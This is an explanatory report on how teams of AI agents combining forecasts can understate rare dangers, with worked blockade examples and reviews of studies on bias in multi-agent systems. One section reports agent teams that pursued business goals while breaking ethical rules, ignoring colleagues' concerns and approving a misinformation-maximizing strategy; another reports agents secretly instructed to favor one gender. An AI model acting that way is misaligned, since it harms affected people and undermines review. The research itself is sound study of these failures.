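E[A²] = ½(E[X₁²] + E[X₂²]) − ¼E[(X₁ − X₂)²]

The two sides differ by the last term, which is zero only if the forecasts never disagree and grows as they disagree more. So an average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes disagree can't be calibrated. Since E[AY] is the larger side, the average is underconfident, meaning that the real frequency of blockades rises and falls more steeply than the average does. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves a more general version, in which the amount of underconfidence also depends on how much the forecasts disagree.

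The table applies this to the logistics, finance and politics agents from the earlier example. Each estimates 25% if its warning sign appears and 5.3% if it doesn't.

| Warning signs in the year | Share of years | Average of the three forecasts | How often a blockade follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| One | 37.4% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| Two | 13.0% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| Three | 2.9% | 25.0% | 75.0% |

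The average is too high in 84% of years and too low in the other 16%, which are the dangerous ones. When the average rises by one percentage point, the frequency of blockades rises by about 2.6 points.

Satopää and colleagues describe averages as too close to 50%, but a later paper by Satopää and Ungar describes them as too close to the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% is already above the base rate, so it should move up, even though 30% is closer to zero than to 100%. Blockades are rare too, so pushing a 30% forecast toward zero would make the error worse.

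#### Why averaging is still popular

Averages have a very good record of estimating quantities. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat. They cite Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a 1906 competition and found that the average was very close to the real weight. In a recent forecasting contest with many sophisticated entries, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

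Galton's method works because each guess is roughly the true weight plus a random error, and the errors cancel. Averaging also makes sense when one agent answers the same question several times from the same evidence. But when agents have different evidence, their forecasts differ because each agent knows something the others don't. Satopää and Ungar distinguish reducing error from collecting information, and show that averaging does only the first.

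One test of whether a combined forecast collects everybody's information is how much it varies. A well-informed forecast moves far from the base rate in both directions, so one that used everybody's information would vary at least as much as the most variable individual forecast. In the example with three signs, a single agent's forecasts have a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points over the years. The standard deviation is 15.1 points for the full-information benchmark, but only 5.2 for the average of the three agents' forecasts. Using a median instead of a mean doesn't solve the problem, because a median also tends to reduce variation.

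An average is still better than a typical member of the group. On squared error, a standard score where lower is better, a single agent in the example scores 0.083, the average of three agents' forecasts scores 0.079, and the full-information benchmark scores 0.067. Krüger shows that the improvement over the typical member equals the amount of disagreement among members. He also shows that, on squared error and a wider family of scores, the average is the forecast closest overall to the members' forecasts. The average is therefore a good summary of what the agents think, but not necessarily of what their evidence supports.

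The theorem assumes that the agents are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging can partly correct this by making the combined estimate more cautious, so a plain average of real agents' estimates may be less biased than the theorem suggests.

### Diluting the one agent that knows something

Now suppose only the politics agent has evidence, a report that is 13.5 times as likely before a blockade as in a quiet year. It correctly estimates a 60% chance of a blockade. The other four agents correctly give the base rate of 10%. The mean of the five forecasts is 20% and the median is 10%, but the group's evidence supports 60%.

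The four forecasts of 10% only repeat the base rate, so they should not change the politics agent's forecast. But taking the mean of all five pulls the result toward 10%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability is even worse here, giving 16%.

Adding more uninformed agents dilutes the informed estimate further. If one of n agents says 60% and the rest say 10%, the mean is 10% plus 50/n percentage points. A team of ten would report 15%, and a team of fifty 11%. A developer who adds specialists in tax, packaging and customs law to make the advice more thorough would make the system less responsive to a warning about the strait.

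Rules designed to resist bad forecasts bias the result the most. Wang and colleagues explain that forecasters favor medians and trimmed means because a few extreme forecasts hardly affect them. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. With these five agents, it would leave out the 60% and one of the 10% forecasts and return 10%. Leaving out the 60% would be useful if the politics agent had misread a report, but here it discards the group's only evidence.

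All this assumes that the other four agents haven't read the report that the politics agent read. If they have read it and concluded that it is irrelevant, they disagree with the politics agent about the evidence, and 60% may well be too high. The five estimates are the same in both cases, so the combining rule must also take into account what each agent has read.

A weighted average could avoid dilution with the right weights. For example, it would return 60% if all the weight went to the politics agent. But Satopää and Ungar show that, for calibrated agents, a weighted average uses all the information in the forecasts only if one agent's information includes everyone else's. The weights would also have to change from year to year, since next year the warning might reach the finance agent.

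### Voting on verdicts instead of evidence

Some systems ask each agent for a yes or no and take the majority. Suppose each of the five agents has its own signal, which is right 80% of the time, both in years with a blockade and in years without one. The signals are independent once we know which kind of year it is. An agent votes "yes" if it considers a blockade more likely than not.

A warning has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, so it raises the odds of a blockade from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. An agent is therefore right to vote "no" with or without a warning. All five agents vote "no" every year, and the system never flags a blockade.

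Someone who saw all five signals could do much better. Three warnings and two all-clears leave the risk at 31%, because each all-clear cancels a warning. Four warnings raise it to 88%, and five to 99%. So the sensible rule is to flag a blockade when at least four signals are warnings, which happens in 74% of years with a blockade and 0.7% of quiet years.

A third method would be to ask each agent whether its signal is a warning, and to flag a blockade if at least three signals are warnings.

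| What the system combines | Blockades flagged | Quiet years with a false alarm | Years judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on whether a blockade is likely | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| The direction of each signal | 94% | 5.8% | 94% |
| All signals together with the base rate | 74% | 0.7% | 97% |

The vote on verdicts is still right in 90% of years, but only because blockades are rare. A developer who measured only the share of correct answers might be satisfied with a system that can't warn of one.

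Condorcet's jury theorem, which people often use to defend majority votes, doesn't apply here. It shows that a majority of independent voters does better than one voter if each is right more than half the time. Each agent's verdict is right 90% of the time, but the verdicts aren't independent. Although the agents' signals are independent, turning each signal into a verdict makes all five agents wrong in exactly the same years.

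A small change in signal quality can reverse the result. A single warning must have a likelihood ratio above 9 to make a blockade more likely than not, so the signal must be right more than 90% of the time. The vote flags no blockades when signals are right 89% of the time, but flags 99% of them when signals are right 91% of the time, even though the group has almost the same information in both cases.

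The 50% cut-off causes much of the trouble. It makes sense only if a missed blockade costs the manufacturer about as much as a false alarm. If a missed blockade costs four times as much, the company should prepare whenever the risk exceeds 20%. Agents that voted on whether the risk exceeded 20% would vote "yes" after a single warning, and the system would perform as shown in the second row of the table. It would catch most blockades, but it would still ignore any warnings beyond the third.

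No agent sees another's vote, so copying doesn't cause this bias. Adding more independent agents doesn't remove it either. In almost every year with a blockade, a hundred agents with signals of this quality would together have overwhelming evidence of it, but all hundred would vote "no".

### Choosing the option with the lowest estimate

Suppose a purchasing team is comparing five suppliers, each with a true risk of 10%, and a separate agent assesses each one. The agents' estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An orchestrator then recommends the supplier with the lowest estimate and reports that estimate.

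On average, the lowest of five independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The reported risk therefore averages 10 − 1.16 × 3, or 6.5%. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the orchestrator tends to choose one that is too low. It reports a figure of 10% or more only when all five estimates are at least 10%, which happens on average once in 32 runs.

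*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's version, a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option turns out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased and no one made a mistake in the analysis.

The effect grows with the number of options. With the same errors, the recommended supplier's reported risk averages 8.3% when there are two suppliers, 7.5% when there are three and 5.4% when there are ten. Searching more widely would make the recommended supplier look safer, although every supplier still has a risk of 10%.

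Real suppliers differ in risk, which makes the effect smaller. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the original paper's wrong figures for the disappointment when three options are at different distances from one another. Both the distances and the disappointment are measured in standard deviations of the estimates' errors.

| Distance between the options' true values | Average disappointment | How often the best option wins |
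|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a distance of 1, so the corrected effect is more than twice as large and fades more slowly. If three suppliers had true risks of 7%, 10% and 13%, and the errors were still 3 points, the reported risk would be about 1.6 points too low on average.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else is known about the suppliers, the supplier with the lowest estimate is still the best guess. But comparing that estimate with a fixed limit can give a wrong answer. Suppose the manufacturer accepts only suppliers with a risk below 8%. All five have a true risk of 10%, so none should pass, but at least one estimate will fall below 8% in 77% of runs.

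Selection can also lead to a worse choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose four suppliers each have a risk of 10%, which the agents estimate with an error of 1 point. A little-known fifth supplier has a risk of 12%, which its agent estimates with an error of 5 points. The fifth supplier is the riskiest, but it will have the lowest estimate about 27% of the time, so an orchestrator that picks the lowest estimate will choose it more often than the 20% expected from a random choice. Such an orchestrator will tend to favor little-known suppliers.

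Whether the optimizer's curse occurs depends on in what sense the estimates are accurate. In these examples, they scatter evenly around the true risk, but they aren't calibrated, because a supplier with an estimate of 6% has a true risk of 10%. A calibrated agent would account for how unreliable its evidence was and keep its estimate closer to what is normal for such suppliers. If every agent's estimate were calibrated in this way, and no agent's evidence was informative about another's supplier, the true risk of the supplier with the lowest estimate would match that estimate on average. A test that only checks whether each agent's errors average zero over many runs would not detect the lack of calibration.

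### Multiplying risks that have the same cause

Suppose the manufacturer can use three shipping routes, and a separate agent studies each one. Every agent correctly finds that its route has a 15% chance of failing this year. To calculate the chance that all three fail, the orchestrator multiplies the three figures and gets 0.15³, or about 0.34%.

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, and these are not. All three routes pass through the strait, and the 10% risk of a blockade accounts for 10 of each route's 15 points. The other 5 points come from separate causes such as strikes and storms. A blockade closes all three routes at once, so the chance that all three fail is at least 10%. The chance that all three fail for unrelated reasons in a year without a blockade adds only about 0.02 points. The orchestrator's figure is therefore too low by a factor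 of 30.

A fourth route through the strait would make the error larger. Multiplying the risks would lower the estimated chance of losing everything from 0.34% to 0.05%, but the true risk would stay at 10%. The company might therefore pay for a backup that gives almost no protection against its main danger.

None of the three agents could have noticed the problem, since each was asked about a single route and answered correctly. Testing their forecasts over many years would confirm that each route fails 15% of the time. But a list of separate probabilities doesn't show how likely the routes are to fail together. A useful report from each agent would have given the 10 percentage points of risk from a blockade separately from the 5 points from everything else.

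### Common risk without a common model

The agents themselves can also fail together, most obviously because they run on the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that using different models may not be enough to prevent this. They show that agents can create a common risk by responding to one another, even if they share no model, prompt or tool. The paper is preliminary and theoretical, and Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, write in a personal capacity.

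In their model, each agent causes some amount of harm, which depends partly on chance and partly on what the other agents are doing:

harm of one agent = λ × (average harm of the others) + its own random part

λ measures how strongly an agent responds to the others, from 0 for not at all to just under 1. Averaging the equation over all agents shows that the group's average harm equals the average of the random parts divided by (1 − λ). In a large group, the average of the random parts is close to their mean. If that mean is 0.15, in arbitrary units of harm, the group's average harm is about 0.17 when λ is 0.1 and 0.375 when λ is 0.6.

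If λ never changes, responding to others raises the level of harm but doesn't make a large group unpredictable. But if agents defer to one another more in a crisis, harm rises throughout the group at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which λ is normally 0.1 but jumps to 0.6 in the 3% of periods with a crisis. They then average the harm over the worst 5% of periods. Three fifths of those are crises and the rest are ordinary periods, so the result is 0.29, compared with 0.17 over all periods. If a large group of agents were independent, the worst periods would be barely worse than the average one.

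Using different models doesn't reduce this risk, because the agents didn't share a model to begin with. Splitting them into separate groups that can't influence one another reduces it slowly as the number of groups grows. The gap between the worst periods and the average falls from 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. This reduction depends on the groups having crises at different times, which is unlikely when a crisis affects a whole market.

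The numbers are illustrative, and the key assumption, that AI agents defer more under stress, is a conjecture that Nagaraj and Lee say nobody has tested. They cite a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herd behavior, using LLMs in place of finance professionals. The LLMs followed their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for people, which suggests that λ is usually low. Agents instructed to maximize profit began to copy when copying was profitable, so an operator's instructions can change λ.

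The model's reasoning about harm also applies to forecasting error, though the two are different. Suppose the manufacturer buys its five agents from five companies and finds that their errors are unrelated on ordinary days. If the agents rely on one another more when news is confusing, their errors could still become correlated during a crisis in the strait. An estimate of the team's reliability based on ordinary days would then be too high.

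### The Queen's question about the financial crisis

Human experts have had a similar problem with risks that nobody added up. In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the credit crunch coming. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting of economists, officials and bankers to discuss her question. Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarized the participants' views in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*.

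According to the letter, everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often well by the usual measures. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. But most risk calculations covered only one part of financial activity, and no single authority was responsible for the imbalances that connected the parts. People may have been right to consider the individual risks small, the letter says, "but the risk to the system as a whole was vast."

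This resembles the three shipping routes, where a correct figure for each led to a wrong figure for all of them together. But the letter also describes other causes, including wishful thinking, herd behavior and bankers who were earning large bonuses. It acknowledges that many people foresaw a crisis, though not its timing or exact form. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements had both issued warnings. So the failure was partly that existing evidence didn't influence decisions, much as when a group ignores its best-informed member.

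The letter drew several rival replies. *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), published by Progressive Economics, rejects the first letter's conclusion that the crisis was a "failure of the collective imagination". It blames the economics profession for becoming arrogant, narrow and closed-minded over many years. If that is right, many of the experts started with the same mistaken view, and combining their judgments more carefully would not have removed it. A team of agents can likewise be biased by how its members' work is combined or by an error they already share. Both letters are opinions about a complicated event, so they can't establish how much each kind of bias contributed.

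### Which way each rule errs

For a rare danger with a common cause, all five distortions can make the risk look too small, but none of them always does.

| Combining rule | When it understates danger | An example where it overstates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate evidence | The evidence is alarming | Three agents each say 4% on independent, reassuring evidence. The average is 4%, but the correct risk is 0.6%. |
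| Averaging with uninformed agents | The informed agent has a warning | The politics agent learns that the navies have withdrawn and says 1%. The mean of the five forecasts is 8% and the median is 10%. |
| Voting on verdicts | The danger is rare | Port delays happen in 90% of years. With signals that are 80% reliable, all five agents vote "yes" even if every signal points to "no" and the correct risk is 0.9%. |
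| Selecting by estimate | The system picks the lowest risk | The system looks for the most dangerous of five suppliers. The highest estimate averages 13.5%, although every supplier is at 10%. |
| Multiplying risks with a common cause | The question is whether all three routes will fail | The question is whether at least one route will fail. Treating them as independent gives 39%, but the correct answer is 24%. |

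The first two distortions are also the hardest to see in overall results, because an average of calibrated forecasts still has a mean error of zero over all years. By contrast, a long enough record would show that the vote on verdicts predicts no blockades when one year in ten has one, and that the estimate for the chosen supplier is too low by 3.5 points on average.

Several distortions can affect the same decision. Suppose all five suppliers ship through the strait in a year with all three warning signs, when the correct risk is 75%. A separate team of five agents assesses each supplier, and averaging lowers each team's estimate to 19%. If these averages also have independent random errors of 3 points, the lowest of the five will be about 15.5%, and the purchasing manager receives that figure.

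## Where has this bias been measured in realistic tasks?

Researchers have compared groups of AI agents with single agents in lending, school records, questions about stereotypes, political discussion and business advice. The groups often behaved differently, sometimes by a wide margin. But in most of these studies the agents were already biased when they worked alone, so the results mainly show how a group changes an existing bias. A 2026 study of business tasks comes closest to showing a new bias, because single agents mostly followed their developer's ethical rules while teams running on the same model often broke them. We know of no study in which accurate agents jointly underestimate geopolitical risk.

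### Income and credit decisions

The earlier example of a team with a larger bias than any of its members came from *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. In that study, 12 multi-agent systems predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and 8 systems predicted whether each of 763 German bank customers was a high credit risk. Each system combined three different models from a pool of ten. The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds and almost always agreed fully by the end. The researchers measured bias as the gap between men and women on several scores, such as the share of correct predictions.

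The table shows this accuracy gap for three teams on the income data. The researchers ran each team in two formats, in which agents either suggested improvements while reading all the others' answers or wrote independent drafts first.

| Models in the team | Gap of each model alone | Gap of the team in the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
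| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

Each of these models was biased on its own. Discussion increased the gap in one team and reduced it in another. In the third team, the gap was equal to or slightly larger than that of the least biased member.

Most changes were small. The median change in the accuracy gap, relative to a member's own gap, was -3% on the income data and -8% on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. The gap in precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) usually grew a little. In the worst 1% of comparisons on the income data, it reached about ten times its original size.

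These extreme figures look worse than they are, because any increase looks large next to a small starting gap. A gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.10 is ten times as big but still smaller than most gaps in the table. If a third of the 488 people were women, different answers about only three or four of them would produce the first team's increase of about 0.02.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompt for single agents told them not to give any reasoning, while the prompt for discussions asked for reasons. Some of the change may therefore come from reasoning rather than from reading other agents' answers.

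### When a group amplifies or suppresses a planted bias

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a multi-agent system predict from school records whether a student would pass a course. They secretly instructed some agents to favor female or male students in borderline cases, then tracked that bias through the system.

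The measure adds the drop in the favored group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's, both compared with the same system without the instruction. If the favored group's rate falls from 30% to 25% and the other group's rises from 30% to 40%, the bias is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

The simplest design had one agent, which made the predictions. The largest combined three agents with an ordinary statistical model. The first agent summarized patterns in the data, and the second made a prediction. If this prediction matched the statistical model's, the system used the model's result. If they differed, a third agent acted as judge. The table shows the bias toward female students on the records of 395 mathematics students. We calculated the fourth column by adding the effects of instructing each agent separately.

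| Model | Single agent, instructed | Three agents, only the predictor instructed | Three agents, sum of the separate effects | Three agents, all instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

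The larger system reduced the bias of a single instructed predictor by about two thirds or more. Neither the statistical model nor the judge that settled disagreements had this bias. When the judge was also given the instruction, the system reduced the bias much less.

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate effects. Their results for Gemini 3 support this, since the joint effect (0.366) was almost twice the sum (0.188). The joint effect for GPT-5.4 also exceeded the sum, but only by about as much as the reported uncertainty. For the other three models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. For every model except GPT-5.4, three instructed agents with a statistical model produced less bias than one instructed agent alone.

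The instruction's effect also depended on which group it favored. For a single agent predicting mathematics results, the average bias was 0.246 when the instruction favored female students and 0.095 when it favored male students. On records from a Portuguese-language course, the effect was stronger when the instruction favored male students. Wu and colleagues attribute this to pass rates, because in each course the instruction had more effect when it favored the group that passed more often. An instruction to avoid false alarms might have more effect on a political-risk agent whose past cases mostly ended calmly, although this is only an analogy.

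### Fair agents can form an unfair system

The agents in these experiments were biased before they interacted. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved mathematically that a system can also be unfair when every part of it is fair. They use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task must have similar chances of a good outcome. For two people u and v, a decision rule is fair if:

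|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

p_u and p_v are the chances that u and v get the good outcome, and D(u, v) measures from 0 to 1 how different they are for this task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, D is 0, so they must have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

In Dwork and Ilvento's simplest example, an employer and a seller of household goods bid for the only advertising space on a website. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them 50% of the time. Ana is furnishing a home, so the seller bids for her 80% of the time and for Ben only 20%. Both advertisers are fair by the definition, because Ana and Ben do differ as buyers of household goods.

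If the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10%, and Ben sees it with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%. Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see it, even though the employer treats them identically.

Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any such rule, and any two tasks that distinguish between people in a non-trivial way, some combinations of fair advertisers produce an unfair result, though not all do. They also cite observational evidence that this happens in practice. Lambrecht and Tucker studied ads meant to be gender-neutral that reached men and women unevenly, because other advertisers competed harder for some groups' attention.

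One remedy is to pick one of the two advertisers at random before either considers the person. If each is picked half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement 25% of the time.

Small differences can also add up over several fair decisions. Dwork and Ilvento point out that a student may mainly care about getting into at least one college. Suppose five colleges decide independently, and each accepts one applicant with a probability of 10% and another with 20%. If D is 0.1 for these applicants, every college is fair. But their chances of at least one acceptance are 41% and 67%, a difference of 26 percentage points.

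This kind of unfairness concerns how a system treats people, but a warning can be lost in the same way as in the advertising example. Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator can report only one concern about each supplier, and always picks the cost agent's concern if there is one. Two suppliers face the same blockade risk, and the politics agent flags each of them half the time. If the cost agent has a concern about the first supplier 80% of the time and about the second 20% of the time, the political warning reaches the purchasing manager 10% of the time for the first and 40% for the second. This can happen even if no agent misjudges anything or influences another.

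### Stereotypes and group size

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* reports how agents answered questions about social groups. The correct choice was always that the answer is unknown, and the other two relied on stereotypes. The main score is the share of conversations in which no agent ends with a stereotyped answer.

On the BBQ benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini agents representing the groups that a question was about avoided stereotypes in 86.4% of cases when they worked alone. In groups of four, they avoided stereotypes in 84.3% of cases when they cooperated, 77.6% when they debated and 26.7% when they competed.

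A group can score lower than a single agent on this measure even if its members never communicate, because a conversation fails if any agent gives a stereotyped answer. Four independent agents that each avoid stereotypes 86.4% of the time would all avoid them in only about 56% of conversations (0.864⁴). So the results for cooperation and debate don't show that communication made these agents more biased.

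The result for competition implies that the agents' own rate of stereotyped answers rose. Without that rise, the score could not have fallen below 1 − 4 × 0.136 = 46%, even if no two agents ever gave stereotyped answers in the same conversation. The competitive setting may be part of the cause, because it encouraged agents to defend their own views strongly.

We can conclude less from the scores alone for smaller models. Single Llama 3.1 8B agents scored 49.9% and competing groups of four scored 17.7%, but we would expect four independent agents to score only 6%.

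Two other comparisons avoid this problem. One counts stereotyped answers from the same agents before and after they communicate. The more than threefold increase mentioned earlier comes from this comparison. It occurred among competing Qwen 2.5 7B agents and is relative to the bias they already had. The other comparison keeps the group at five agents but varies how many other agents each one can read. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents scored 70.7% when everyone read everyone else and 83.9% when they were connected in a chain. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 81.8% and 86.9%.

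Li, Liu and Feng (2026) found in *From Single to Societal* that agents were more likely to conform to others with the same assigned persona.

### Political opinions that drift in conversation

Some biases appear only after several rounds of conversation. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) paired agents told to hold the same strong political opinion, such as both supporting or both opposing government healthcare for everyone. They tested nine models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, on eight topics. For each combination of model, topic and political side, they ran 50 conversations of 20 messages each.

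Two agents that already agree give each other no reason to change sides, so the researchers counted any such change as bias. Agents often changed sides, especially when both began with conservative opinions, and the shifts grew over the conversation. Questionnaires, the usual way to test a single model for political bias, did not detect these shifts.

The agents were probably biased to begin with. Coppolillo and colleagues attribute the drift to the models' own tendencies rather than to persuasion, and other research has found that many LLMs lean liberal. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* describes a similar pattern, in which pairs of agents typically moved toward one particular opinion on each topic, usually after a single round. Agents that started further from that opinion moved more. As in the naming game, testing agents outside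 a conversation can miss a bias that affects the conversation's outcome.

The method may exaggerate the drift. After each message that expressed an opinion, Llama 3 70B classified the opinion, and the program rewrote the agent's instructions to match. The classifier scored 0.84 out of 1 against human labels on a standard accuracy measure. When it misclassified a message, the program could instruct the agent to hold an opinion that the agent had not expressed, and the next messages would then look like drift.

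A politics agent instructed to argue for caution might also become less cautious over a long discussion. But political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so we can't learn from this experiment whether a group's forecasts would become more or less accurate.

### Teams that meet business goals and break ethical rules

The largest differences between single agents and teams come from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers work at the AI developer Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS, a research training program. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model:

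- **Consultancy (ten tasks):** propose a plan for a client, such as raising a regional bank's profits. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US regulator had accused a company of breaking the law.
- **News recommendation:** write software that picks 50 articles to attract as many views as possible, when false articles tend to attract more.
- **Sepsis treatment:** write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

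Each result received a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, an LLM judged ethics using rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, calculated from the study's regressions.

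| Task | Claude Opus 4.1: business | Claude Opus 4.1: ethics | Claude Opus 4.5: business | Claude Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single Opus 4.1 agents were mostly ethical by this standard. People who rated 74 consultancy proposals without knowing their source gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The LLM judge gave single agents 0.85 and teams 0.42.

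Single agents refused unethical requests more often than groups did, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. But refusals accounted for only about 22% of the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1. On the original seven-point scale, the gap was 2.9 points with refusals included and 2.3 with them excluded.

#### How the teams lost sight of ethics

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Managers split the work into narrow jobs, and agents with jobs such as financial projections contributed without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles emailed their concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered ethics explicitly.

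Reviewers did not reliably help. In one news-recommendation run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

To try to make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single consultant a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate their discussion, and they allowed the single programmer more attempts. They also tested 90 differently organized consultancies, and the gap didn't depend strongly on their structure.

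#### How far the result extends

The gap depended heavily on the model. It almost vanished for Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings but stayed the same in news recommendation, where the newer model made single agents and teams more ethical by equal amounts. The gap was large for Sonnet 4. The researchers found no general gap for GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini teams often failed to format their emails correctly. All these models date from 2025, so the size of the gap in current systems is unknown.

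Most of this study is about priorities, not errors of fact. For example, a consultant that recommends discriminatory lending may predict the profits correctly. The sepsis task comes closer to measuring underestimated danger, because its ethics score fell when the software classified seriously ill patients as safe to discharge. Software written by Opus 4.1 teams missed more of these patients than software written by single agents. However, the task rewarded low costs, so the teams may have accepted more missed cases to save money rather than misjudged the risk.

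### Do accurate agents jointly underestimate geopolitical risk?

As far as we know, nobody has measured this bias in a realistic task. A study would have to show that agents forecast wars, blockades or sanctions accurately on their own, but that a system of the same agents produces forecasts that are consistently too low. Existing studies show only parts of this.

Studies of international events have mostly tested single models. Spiro and Nemkova found biases in both directions in such models, so their results give no reason to expect that a group would always err toward calm.

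Studies of groups, such as HiddenBench, show that agents can fail to combine their evidence, but these studies used only invented tasks. In the sepsis study, a team produced software that missed more cases of sepsis, a real danger, but the team was under pressure to save money. None of these studies measures how often the same failures would occur in political forecasting, or in which direction they would usually bias the forecasts.

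Research on forecasting agents doesn't fill the gap either. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) reviews systems that use LLMs to make predictions. Some systems that search for evidence have come close to human forecasters on selected sets of questions, though LLM forecasters are often poorly calibrated. The review's five areas of application are finance, weather, health, energy and operations, and don't include international politics.

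Xu and colleagues also note that geopolitical forecasts are hard to test on past events, because a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a document that wasn't available at the time. Testing on future events avoids this, but wars and blockades are rare, so it could take years to collect enough cases.

### Where the bias could enter an investment system

In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe a system of 44 agents that decides how to divide money among 18 kinds of assets, such as US shares, government bonds and gold. They report one illustrative run from March 2026 and stress that it is not evidence of good performance. They did not measure bias, but we infer from the design that a geopolitical warning could lose influence at the following points.

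#### One agent's view of the economy reaches all the others

A macro agent first classifies the economy as expanding, late in its cycle, in recession or recovering. It scores growth, inflation, monetary policy and financial conditions, and all later agents work from its conclusion. In the March run, this agent identified an oil supply shock from the conflict involving Iran. But geopolitical risk has no score of its own, so a threat affects the classification only through its expected effect on the four scores. A blockade that hasn't yet moved prices might have little influence on any of them.

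The other agents could still find a threat that the macro agent misses, because they also search for information about their own assets. But each one studies a single kind of asset, so it wouldn't see the combined loss if a blockade hurt shares, corporate bonds and emerging-market debt at the same time. Another agent uses historical data and economic forecasts to estimate how the assets move together, but it might understate the connection if the data contain no similar event.

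The agents also can't depart far from standard methods. Each one calculates an asset's expected return using several methods, then chooses or blends the results, but its final estimate must fall between the lowest and highest results. If every method relies on data from peaceful years, an agent that correctly predicts a blockade can't lower its estimate enough to account for it.

#### The final combination favors agreement

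Another twenty-one agents each propose a portfolio, using the same estimates of returns and of how assets move together, so an error in these estimates could affect many of the proposals. Each agent reviews two proposals and votes on all of them. An agent acting as chief investment officer then chooses how to combine the proposals.

In the March run, this agent gave more weight to portfolios closer to the average of all the proposals. With equal weights, each proposal would have received 4.8%. The proposal that came first in the vote received 3.1% because it was far from the average, and one that came 19th received 11.1%.

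Ang and colleagues defend this choice as a safe response to uncertain return estimates, and they may well be right. But the choice would be harmful if one proposal was unusual because its agent had understood a danger that the others had missed.

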